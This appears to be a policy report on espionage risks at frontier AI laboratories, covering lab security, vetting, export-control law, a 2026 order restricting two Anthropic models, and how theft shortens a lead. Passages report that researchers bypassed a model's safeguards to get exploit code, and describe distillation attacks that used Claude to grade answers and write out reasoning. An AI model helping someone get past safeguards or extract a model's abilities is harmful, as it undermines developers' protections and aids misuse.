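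Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale of security levels for algorithmic secrets. At the top level, a laboratory would limit some secrets to people with clearance from a single country, ban remote work on them and perhaps house staff on site. It could then lose the foreign researchers who devised some of those secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that planted employees are difficult to detect even at the fourth level, and they rely on compartments to limit what such employees can reach.

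### What the laboratories promise

Frontier laboratories publish safety frameworks that call for stronger security for more dangerous models. Most of the security commitments in these frameworks concern theft of model weights, so a laboratory could meet them and still have its training methods stolen.

Anthropic stated most clearly which attackers its security was meant to stop. In May 2025 it applied a standard called ASL-3 to its newest model, requiring two-person authorisation for access to the weights and limiting the rate at which data could leave the servers. The standard was meant to protect against criminal hackers, corporate spies and most employees, but not against state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", roughly those who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Until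 Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the standard therefore excluded the two kinds of attacker that matter most in foreign espionage.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's security levels to recommend roughly SL2 for models that could help someone build a biological weapon and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. SL4 would protect against ordinary state operations, but these were recommendations for future models across the industry and did not describe the company's security at the time.

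OpenAI's April 2025 framework describes its controls by type, such as restricted access and independent audits, and does not use RAND's security levels. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promises to protect its most dangerous category of model against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". That wording doesn't make clear whether Meta expects to stop theft by a state.

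Laboratories may also fall short of the published standards in practice. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. RAND rules that out from SL2 upwards.

### What the laboratories do

OpenAI's measures are the best documented. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had installed fingerprint readers and was limiting who could see or discuss new algorithms, a practice the company calls tenting. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* reports that OpenAI's computers could connect to the outside world only with approval. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that only people formally "read in" to a project could discuss it. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach.

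By October 2026, OpenAI was training staff to expect approaches from spies. The Wall Street Journal's report, carried by Mint, relies on unnamed people familiar with the sessions. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and turns out to be a spy. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. Some sessions cover seduction and include a story in which a foreign intelligence service sends a blond woman, then a redhead, then a young man to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. Employees of Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

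Constantin summarises a November 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, installed turnstiles, and put private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It cited an unnamed person familiar with each company's plans. Meta's superintelligence laboratory reportedly occupies a Menlo Park building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

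Some of the laboratories' security measures are on the record. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. These disclosures show that security programmes exist, but not how often they catch anyone.

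Reuters, in an article carried by NDTV, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security. Five unnamed people said that the company had kept most of its code in one repository and much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, which employees often modified. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights or critical details of its models, and that its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict controls. It also said that it now reviews its tools regularly. One source said that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

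In July 2026, Hacktron's three researchers got into OpenAI through a public web forum, where fingerprint readers and turnstiles offered no protection. The time and cost of the intrusion roughly match RAND's second category of attacker. One success doesn't prove that OpenAI's security was below the second level, which is supposed to stop most such attempts, not all.

### Risk-based vetting

In a July 2026 article on the website Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel argue that laboratories should decide whom to vet, and how closely, based on the harm a person could do with their access rather than on their nationality. They take their model from companies that handle export-controlled technology, which already have written plans for deciding which foreign employees may see it.

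One proposal would vet laboratory employees in three tiers. For most employees, a laboratory would check immigration status and government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, would also face a review of their "substantive contacts". The term comes from US arms export rules and covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. The few people who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would also fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, under standards adapted from those for security clearances.

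A tiered system also reduces false alarms. The hypothetical test that cleared 95% of innocent people would wrongly flag about 50 people in a laboratory of 1,000, but only about one if the laboratory tested only the 20 people with the most dangerous access.

The contacts review is the weakest part of the proposal. A researcher who telephones his mother in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national, so a careless reviewer could in effect reintroduce nationality as a criterion. The reviewer would have to ask who the contacts are and what they want. The upper tiers also focus on access to models, so they fit less well for a researcher who knows a valuable training recipe but does not work with the weights.

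California law is another obstacle to vetting. A laboratory that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must tell the person in writing, get permission and let him request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government hold the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already allows agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting. Khawam and Schnabel also suggest that Congress override the state's procedures for a narrow set of jobs. The right to a copy is meant to help an employee discover and correct a mistake about him, and either change would make that harder.

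### What discrimination law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more workers from treating people worse because of their race or national origin, which includes ancestry. The ban covers assignments and working conditions as well as hiring. A laboratory that questioned only employees with Chinese surnames about their relatives, or moved those employees off secret projects, would very probably break the law even if it fired no one.

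The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that Title VII does not forbid discrimination by citizenship as such, unless the employer uses citizenship as a cover for discriminating by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing, but it protects mainly US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. An engineer on an H-1B visa lacks that protection but may still be able to sue under Section 1981, a civil rights law dating from 1866, which the federal appeals court for California reads as forbidding private employers to discriminate against non-citizens.

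US anti-discrimination law makes exceptions where a statute, regulation, executive order or government contract requires an employer to consider citizenship, and where the government has imposed security requirements on a job. A company's own fear of spies is not enough. Employers must also avoid unlawful discrimination when they comply with export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

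No federal law forbids an employer to ask about relatives abroad, but a laboratory faces less legal risk if it asks everyone in the same job and considers each answer individually. If it automatically excluded anyone with a parent in China, it would mostly exclude people of Chinese origin, and a court could require it to show that the rule was necessary for the job. Reviewing employees' foreign contacts based on their access is therefore less legally risky than a nationality rule, provided that the review also covers American-born employees, such as an engineer with a business in Shenzhen.

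### The costs of secrecy

Tenting at OpenAI frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM, though nobody has published a measure of the delay. In the example of Dr. Chen, getting an answer that a colleague could have given in minutes requires a request for a summary, an authorisation and a logged transfer. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly accepted that the strictest measures were effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether any particular secret was worth the cost.

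Secrecy can also make an AI system less safe, because fewer people are in a position to notice a mistake. If each researcher who can examine a training method has a 5% chance of spotting a dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one of 100 researchers spots it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. With only ten researchers, the chance is about 40%. These figures are invented, and real reviewers overlook many of the same things, but having more reviewers still makes a flaw more likely to be found. Richard Feynman recalled that during the atomic bomb project, workers at the Oak Ridge plant were storing uranium in dangerous amounts because the army's secrecy rules had kept them from learning what made it dangerous.

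RAND proposes letting more people work with a model through software that prevents them from copying it. This suits researchers who test the model's behavior, but it is harder to arrange for those who study its internals. It also doesn't help people who need to read a secret training method to judge whether the method is safe.

Confidentiality agreements can also silence people who see a problem. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate agreement for each compartment. Each would need an explicit exception allowing employees to report safety concerns to a reviewer cleared to receive them.

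Distrust among colleagues is harder to measure. Staff who learn to suspect friendly acquaintances outside work may start to suspect their colleagues, especially those who take calls in Mandarin or Farsi. City AM reports rising concern about xenophobia in sensitive jobs at technology companies, where many engineers are of Asian descent. A laboratory can reduce the damage by monitoring everyone with the same access in the same way, including executives, and by telling staff what it records.

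## Government restrictions on foreign researchers

The US government restricts what foreign researchers may learn at work mainly through export law, which treats showing some kinds of technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it. This law had little effect on most AI research until June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic, from accessing two of the company's models. The ban lasted 18 days. Since then a former laboratory researcher and a campaign group have argued for lasting limits.

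### How the deemed-export rule works

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. When a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations count this as a "deemed export." Showing a document on a screen, giving a tour that reveals how a machine works, or explaining the technology in conversation can each be a release.

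A company first checks whether the rules cover the material it wants to share. They define technology as information needed to develop, make or use an item, and the Commerce Control List shows which technologies need a licence for which countries. The rules exclude published information and most basic research that the researchers intend to publish, so anyone may discuss a conference paper with anyone. Most unlisted technology can also go to most countries without a licence. The list includes methods for making certain advanced chips but generally not a laboratory's unpublished methods for training a language model, although a rival might pay far more for the training methods.

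The company then checks whether the person is a "foreign person", meaning anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. An engineer on an H-1B visa is a foreign person no matter how long she has lived in the United States.

Commerce treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign researcher as an export to the researcher's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so someone born in Shanghai who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The company needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to that country, unless an exception applies. According to Khawam and Schnabel, exceptions let companies share some technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application concerns one person and includes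 a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employee may not have access to the controlled work until officials decide.

AI models complicate the first step. When an employee tests whether an unreleased model can help build a weapon, the answer may contain controlled information, and nobody could have classified that answer before the model produced it. Companies in other industries log who opened which stored files. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that AI laboratories instead log what staff ask internal models and what the models produce.

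The rule is based on the assumption that foreigners will eventually take what they have learned home. That assumption is weaker for permanent residents, who have the right to live and work in the United States indefinitely, so they are exempt. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 uses the same definition of a foreign person, so the department could not easily drop the exemption on its own.

### The stricter rules for rocket makers

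Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, compared AI laboratories with defence contractors, which he said face strict background checks and limits on hiring foreign nationals. According to NDTV, he gave SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket maker SpaceX, as an example.

SpaceX builds rockets, which fall under separate rules, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These cover weapons and other military items, and the technical data needed to design and make them. They are stricter than the Commerce rules. They count every citizenship a person holds or has held, so the researcher from Shanghai would still count as Chinese after becoming Canadian. The State Department also has a policy of refusing licences for China, which in practice shuts Chinese nationals on work visas out of the technical work.

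The arms export rules define a foreign person in nearly the same way as the Commerce Department's export rules. SpaceX may give rocket designs to a refugee, or to a permanent resident from China or Saudi Arabia, without a licence. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum and had wrongly claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department dropped the case in February 2025, after the change of administration, and no court ruled on the allegation.

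The arms rules also do not require a background check on everyone who may see the data. The checks that Coxon seems to have in mind come mostly with security clearances, which the government normally gives only to citizens and only for classified work. A law that only put frontier laboratories under SpaceX's export rules would keep out many Chinese visa holders, but it would not require background checks on the people who remained.

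### What a rule based on immigration status misses

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer charged over the hidden recorder, is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States, according to the Justice Department, as reported by Mint. Linwei Ding had been a permanent resident for about a year when he began copying Google's files. Neither man was a foreign person under export law at the time, so the Commerce and arms rules would not have restricted their access.

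Two cases are too few to show that permanent residents are a greater risk than visa holders, but they do show how the exemption works in practice. A Chinese engineer who is barred from a project can join it as soon as he receives his green card, even though he has the same parents in Shanghai and the same debts. The laboratory can tell from his new status that he has decided to stay and that the immigration authorities have checked him, but not whether a foreign service has approached him.

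Congress could drop the exemption and admit only citizens. That rule would have excluded Ding and Alfozan, though perhaps not Alfozan for much longer, since he had a citizenship interview in November 2026. It would not have excluded Ahmad Abouammo, the US citizen who spied on Twitter users for Saudi officials. The rule would also exclude many other people, including researchers who fled the governments it is meant to guard against.

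Green card waits further distort any restriction that exempts green card holders. US law caps the share of employment-based green cards that can go to people born in any one country, and applicants from India and China wait longest. A Russian or Iranian engineer could therefore become exempt years before an Indian colleague who applied on the same day, even though American officials rarely name India when they warn about espionage.

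One existing restriction is based on place of study. Since June 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas if they have ties to institutions that support China's policy of putting civilian research to military use. By that September, the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. The proclamation can keep students out before they have access to a laboratory, but it doesn't apply to a graduate of the same university who came in 2012 and now holds a green card.

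### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that make it refuse many requests about hacking, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government sent the company a letter on 12 June ordering it to suspend all use of the two models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order explicitly included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

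In a signed letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an individual licence before any export, including a deemed export, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a News Times repost of a Bloomberg report.

Accounts differ on whom the letter covered. Fortune (2026) wrote of "non-citizen employees", which would include permanent residents. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the letter, uses the legal term "foreign person", which ordinarily excludes green-card holders, so they could have kept using both models. If that reading is right, someone in Alfozan's position at Anthropic would have kept access, while a British colleague on a work visa would have lost it.

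The reasons officials gave mostly concerned misuse of the models, not the staff. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. An unnamed person told Albergotti (2026) that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). None of these accounts mentions an employee passing anything to a foreign state.

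Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the flaw. In its tests, several older and weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same weaknesses. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in a post quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the chief executive had refused. Sacks said officials had imposed the restriction reluctantly.

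Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned off both models for everyone, rather than only for foreign users, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account normally records an email address and a means of payment, neither of which establishes nationality. Customers would have faced the same difficulty with their own staff, because an engineer in Texas might use the model through an office program without knowing which model answered. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such indirect use by foreign employees could also count as a deemed export.

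### The disputed legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters cited an export control expert who said that Commerce had never used that power before. The second, in the regulations, lets the department tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service in a listed country will get the item.

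Commerce often sends chipmakers such "is-informed" letters about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that a letter covering every foreigner in the world was different. The second power is tied to a list of countries, yet the letter required the same licence for a Canadian as for a Russian.

It was harder to say whether anything had been exported, because a customer who types a question and reads the reply receives neither the weights nor the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated this kind of remote software use as not being an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada,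 sued to have the order struck down.

These objections apply most strongly to customers. A researcher inside the laboratory may read the training code, and the deemed-export rule has always covered source code that is on the control list. If Commerce first listed the code or methods behind frontier models, a later order aimed at laboratory staff would have a stronger legal basis than the letter of 12 June.

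### The exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff

In a second letter, sent on 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also removed the licence requirement for foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms if circumstances changed.

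The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days the exemption let Anthropic's foreign researchers use the version with fewer safeguards while the requirement still applied to Fable 5, the safer one. Officials who feared that these researchers would misuse the models would probably not have released the version with fewer safeguards first. The researchers seem to have lost access because the order was written to apply worldwide, and to have regained it once someone noticed that the company needed them.

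Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts. According to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick wrote in his final letter that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. The company's published commitments include early access for government testers, faster reports of misuse and joint research. None of them concerns the nationality or vetting of its employees, so the only public terms for foreign staff are those of the 26 June exemption, which was no longer needed once the controls ended.

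The order was a poor defence against espionage because it withheld the finished models from people who could still read the documents and code that explained how to build them. An employee who wanted to help a foreign state would have lost a useful tool for 18 days but would still have known how the models were trained.

It still frightened the industry. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that administration officials had already suggested barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, but left the idea out of a 2 June executive order after companies objected. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays the same outlet's account of a message to staff from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon said OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that the country's lead depended on hiring the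 best people from anywhere.

### Bills and rules since October

Alfozan's arrest in October 2026 brought more warnings from officials but no public proposal to remove foreign staff. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, called commercial and state espionage "realities" and cited the case as a sign of how far people would go. He did not describe it as the work of a state, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The force set up committees on reporting, infrastructure and law enforcement.

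Congress has focused mostly on chips. IANS reported in *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) that two senators introduced four bills in August whose aims included protecting American technology from foreign espionage. The pressure grew in November with the scandal that led Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the board reinstated him as chief executive 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it.

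Senator Chuck Schumer then pressed for quick votes on the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, and demanded a briefing on Chinese efforts to obtain information from Nvidia and AI companies, according to Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns*. All three bills cover chips and the machines that make them. NPR reported that the government had also tightened controls on remote access to AI technology, where its powers had been in doubt in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities taking office in January will press for laws on frontier models and national security, but that a Republican president could block them.

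At the start of December, no bill to bar foreign nationals from laboratory jobs appeared to be near a vote, but the department can send another letter without new legislation.

### The arguments for and against exclusion

Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic control of AI, considers foreign nationals at AI companies a threat to national security. Its chair, Amy Kremer, told Fox News Digital that a spy does not have to steal a model, because it is also valuable to know what a company is working on and who its partners are. She is right, and this applies to any employee who hears such things. Mint's article presents Alfozan and Ding, both permanent residents at the time, as background to her warning.

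A better argument for a nationality rule than those two cases is that it is cheap and quick to apply. A laboratory can check a passport in minutes, while a serious investigation of one person takes months and may still reach the wrong answer. If a theft would be disastrous and the government could not vet thousands of researchers in time, a crude rule might be better than none. Foreign nationals are also, on average, easier for their home governments to reach, since they need to renew their passports and are more likely to travel home. But nobody has measured how much more likely this makes them to spy.

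The main argument against these restrictions is that the researchers would go elsewhere. Khawam and Schnabel point to Qiming, one of the programmes through which China recruits scientists, and argue that a policy which treats every foreigner as a suspect would send talent to America's competitors. Losing people already employed at a laboratory would do more harm, because they would leave with everything they remember. A rule meant to protect a few algorithmic secrets could put hundreds of people who know them on the job market at once.

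Qian Xuesen's case is the classic warning about the risks of restricting foreign researchers. He was a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology when the US government withdrew his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties. The government kept him under restrictions for five years, then let him go to China in 1955, in effect in exchange for American prisoners. He went on to lead the development of China's missiles. No one ever proved that he had spied. The United States lost his expertise, and it has never been clear what security it gained. He might have returned to China anyway, and one case from the 1950s can't show how today's researchers would behave.

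Exclusion also affects the people who remain, though less visibly. Advocates for Asian American scientists, such as the Asian American Scholar Forum, argue that rules aimed at Chinese nationals soon lead to suspicion of anyone with a Chinese name. The Justice Department's recent campaign against Chinese espionage is a partial test of that claim.

### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in November 2018. Under it, prosecutors were to prioritize the theft of trade secrets for China and look for "non-traditional collectors" in universities and laboratories. The Justice Department never published a complete list of the initiative's cases or a definition of which cases qualified.

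In December 2021, MIT Technology Review compiled its own list of China Initiative cases from Justice Department announcements and court records. It found 77 cases with 148 defendants, about 88% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others were hacking or export cases, and 23 concerned what the magazine called research integrity, usually an academic's failure to tell a university or funding agency about a post or grant in China.

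About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted by then. The share was low partly because many of the rest were in China, where no American court could try them, and other cases were still open. The initiative's strong cases included those against Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who pursued GE Aviation's designs, and Xiaorong You, the engineer who took the can-coating formulas. Both were convicted.

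Prosecutors fared much worse in their cases against academics. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first to stand trial. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, lost his job after a jury convicted him on four counts. The trial judge threw out three of them, and an appeals court overturned the last in July 2024, nearly five years after his arrest. In the best-known conviction, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber was found guilty of lying about his Chinese funding and of tax offences. Lieber is not of Chinese descent, and prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets.

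Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that bias had driven any decision, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to revive a version of it, over the objections of Asian American groups, but the bill did not become law.

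The initiative is an imperfect test of excluding researchers, because it prosecuted people rather than setting rules for hiring them. Still, when officials shifted from looking for stolen secrets to looking for connections with China, which are far easier to find, they found many connections and little espionage. A rule that restricted researchers because of such connections would also target connections instead of theft.

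### The survey by Xie and colleagues

In *Caught in the Crossfire*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2023, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues tried to measure the effect on scientists. They used an online survey that the Asian American Scholar Forum had run between December 2021 and March 2022, the last months of the initiative. The respondents were 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities, including citizens and foreign nationals.

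Of the researchers surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, 42% were afraid to conduct research there, and 61% had thought about leaving. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying, mostly because they feared that a paperwork mistake could lead to legal trouble. Yet 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

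A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points on the 61% figure. But respondents chose whether to answer a survey from a group that campaigned on the subject, and worried people may have been more likely to take part. The survey also has no earlier round for comparison, and it followed two years of hostility towards Asian Americans during the pandemic. It is good evidence that fear was widespread among respondents, but weaker evidence of how much of that fear the initiative caused.

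Researchers who tracked the addresses on scientists' publications found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The increase also coincided with the pandemic, tighter visa rules and better-funded posts in China. The follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang showed that most established AI researchers stayed. Some of the 61% who had thought about leaving may have stayed but stopped doing work that could draw attention to them.

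For a laboratory, the finding about paperwork may matter more than the departures. Scientists who had done nothing wrong had learned to avoid contact with the government, but an AI researcher who has received a threatening call about his family needs to contact it.

### China's travel limits on its own researchers

The Chinese government also appears to see AI researchers as a security risk. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that Washington might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the telecoms company Huawei, at the request of the United States in 2018. Those who did travel had to report their plans beforehand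 and, on their return, say what they had done and whom they had met.

In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and could not travel freely. The Chinese developer's cheap, capable models had startled American laboratories two months earlier. This report and the Journal's both rely on unnamed people, and Beijing has not published any such policy. The Journal described guidance rather than a formal ban.

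If the reports are accurate, Chinese officials think that what researchers know is worth protecting, and that someone could obtain it from them during a few days abroad. China restricts travel, while the American proposals would restrict access. China's approach has drawbacks, because researchers who can't attend foreign conferences learn less from the people there, and those who have had to surrender their passports have a new reason to leave for good when they get them back.

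## What successful espionage would change

A laboratory's lead over a foreign rival is the time between when it finishes a model and when the rival has one as good. The rival can catch up through its own research or by stealing the advance and putting it to use, so the lead lasts at most as long as the faster route takes. It may be shorter, because even a partial theft can speed up the rival's own work. If the laboratory doubles its research budget, the rival may need longer to catch up through research, but the lead does not grow if theft was already faster.

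### The effect on a seven-month lead

Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, citing an average since 2023 from the research group Epoch AI. The table below uses seven months for *L*, and its other figures are invented: the leader's training run takes three months, a thief needs half a month to get stolen weights running, and a rival needs a month to adapt a stolen training recipe before starting its own run. The rival's run also takes three months, or six with half as many chips.

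| What the rival steals | When | Time to put it to use | *T* | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 month after the model is finished | 0.5 months | 1.5 | 1.5 months |
| Weights | 7 months after | 0.5 months | 7.5 | 7 months |
| Recipe, equal chips | 1 month after | 4 months | 5 | 5 months |
| Recipe, half the chips | 1 month after | 7 months | 8 | 7 months |
| Recipe, equal chips | 3 months before | 4 months | 1 | 1 month |
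| Recipe, half the chips | 3 months before | 7 months | 4 | 4 months |

A spy can steal the training recipe before the model exists. A rival with plenty of chips that gets the recipe on the day the leader starts training finishes only a month behind, sooner than if it had copied the weights a month after completion. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent than protecting weights, at least against such a rival. If the rival has half the chips and steals the recipe late, the recipe doesn't help it match this model, because its own work would produce a comparable one sooner, but it might still improve the rival's next model.

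Seven months is probably too low for *L*. The measured gap already reflects whatever Chinese developers have gained from theft and copying, and without those gains it might have been ten months or a year. Laboratories also test new models before releasing them, so the newest model a spy could steal may be well ahead of the newest one on sale.

### Chips, know-how and ageing models

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up two terabytes, so running it would take 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the model, plus a few more for the calculations. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, an intelligence service could use it to process a billion tokens, about 750 million words, for $5,000. A thief short of chips could easily use the model to search a power company's software for weaknesses,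 but couldn't offer it to hundreds of millions of customers.

Chips are a much tighter limit on the use of stolen training methods. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and many Chinese developers responded by renting computing power from data centres abroad, especially in South-east Asia. In November 2026 Washington said that data centres would need a licence to rent more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese clients. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the Shanghai investor Bob Chen describes the chip rules and US measures against copying as a "total lockdown" in the short term. His earlier online post about the "darkest hour" of China's AI models circulated widely before it was taken down.

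Chinese developers already use Huawei's chips to run models, but until recently they mostly preferred Nvidia's for training. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next main models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says his company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. If these chips work well, a shortage of American chips will matter less to a thief. The November rule was only weeks old at the start of December, too recent to have affected any model on sale.

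The Soviet atomic bomb is a useful comparison. By 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union did not test a close copy until August 1949, partly because it had to find enough uranium and build reactors. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

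Missing know-how can also delay a thief. A stolen recipe may depend on software that exists only inside the laboratory, or leave out a step that everyone there takes for granted. Linwei Ding had some 14,000 pages of Google's documents, and his lawyers say his start-up is defunct, though his arrest may explain that better than any gap in the documents.

A stolen model also goes out of date. If the rival has the weights running 1.5 months after the leader finished the model, and the leader keeps improving at a steady rate, the gap grows by a month every month. After another 5.5 months, the gap is back to seven months and the rival's own models are as good as the stolen one. To stay close, the rival has to steal again. If it took the latest model every three months, its lag would vary between 1.5 and 4.5 months, but each theft would give the laboratory another chance to notice.

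This calculation assumes that the stolen model doesn't help the rival's own researchers. If they use it to write code, run experiments or generate training data, *L* falls as well, and some of the benefit lasts after the model is obsolete.

### Distillation needs no spy

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it questions. In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep the best answers and train a weaker "student" model on them. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model, assembling 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these examples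 to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which provides the scores needed for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers). DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given. That reasoning shows a student model how to reach an answer.

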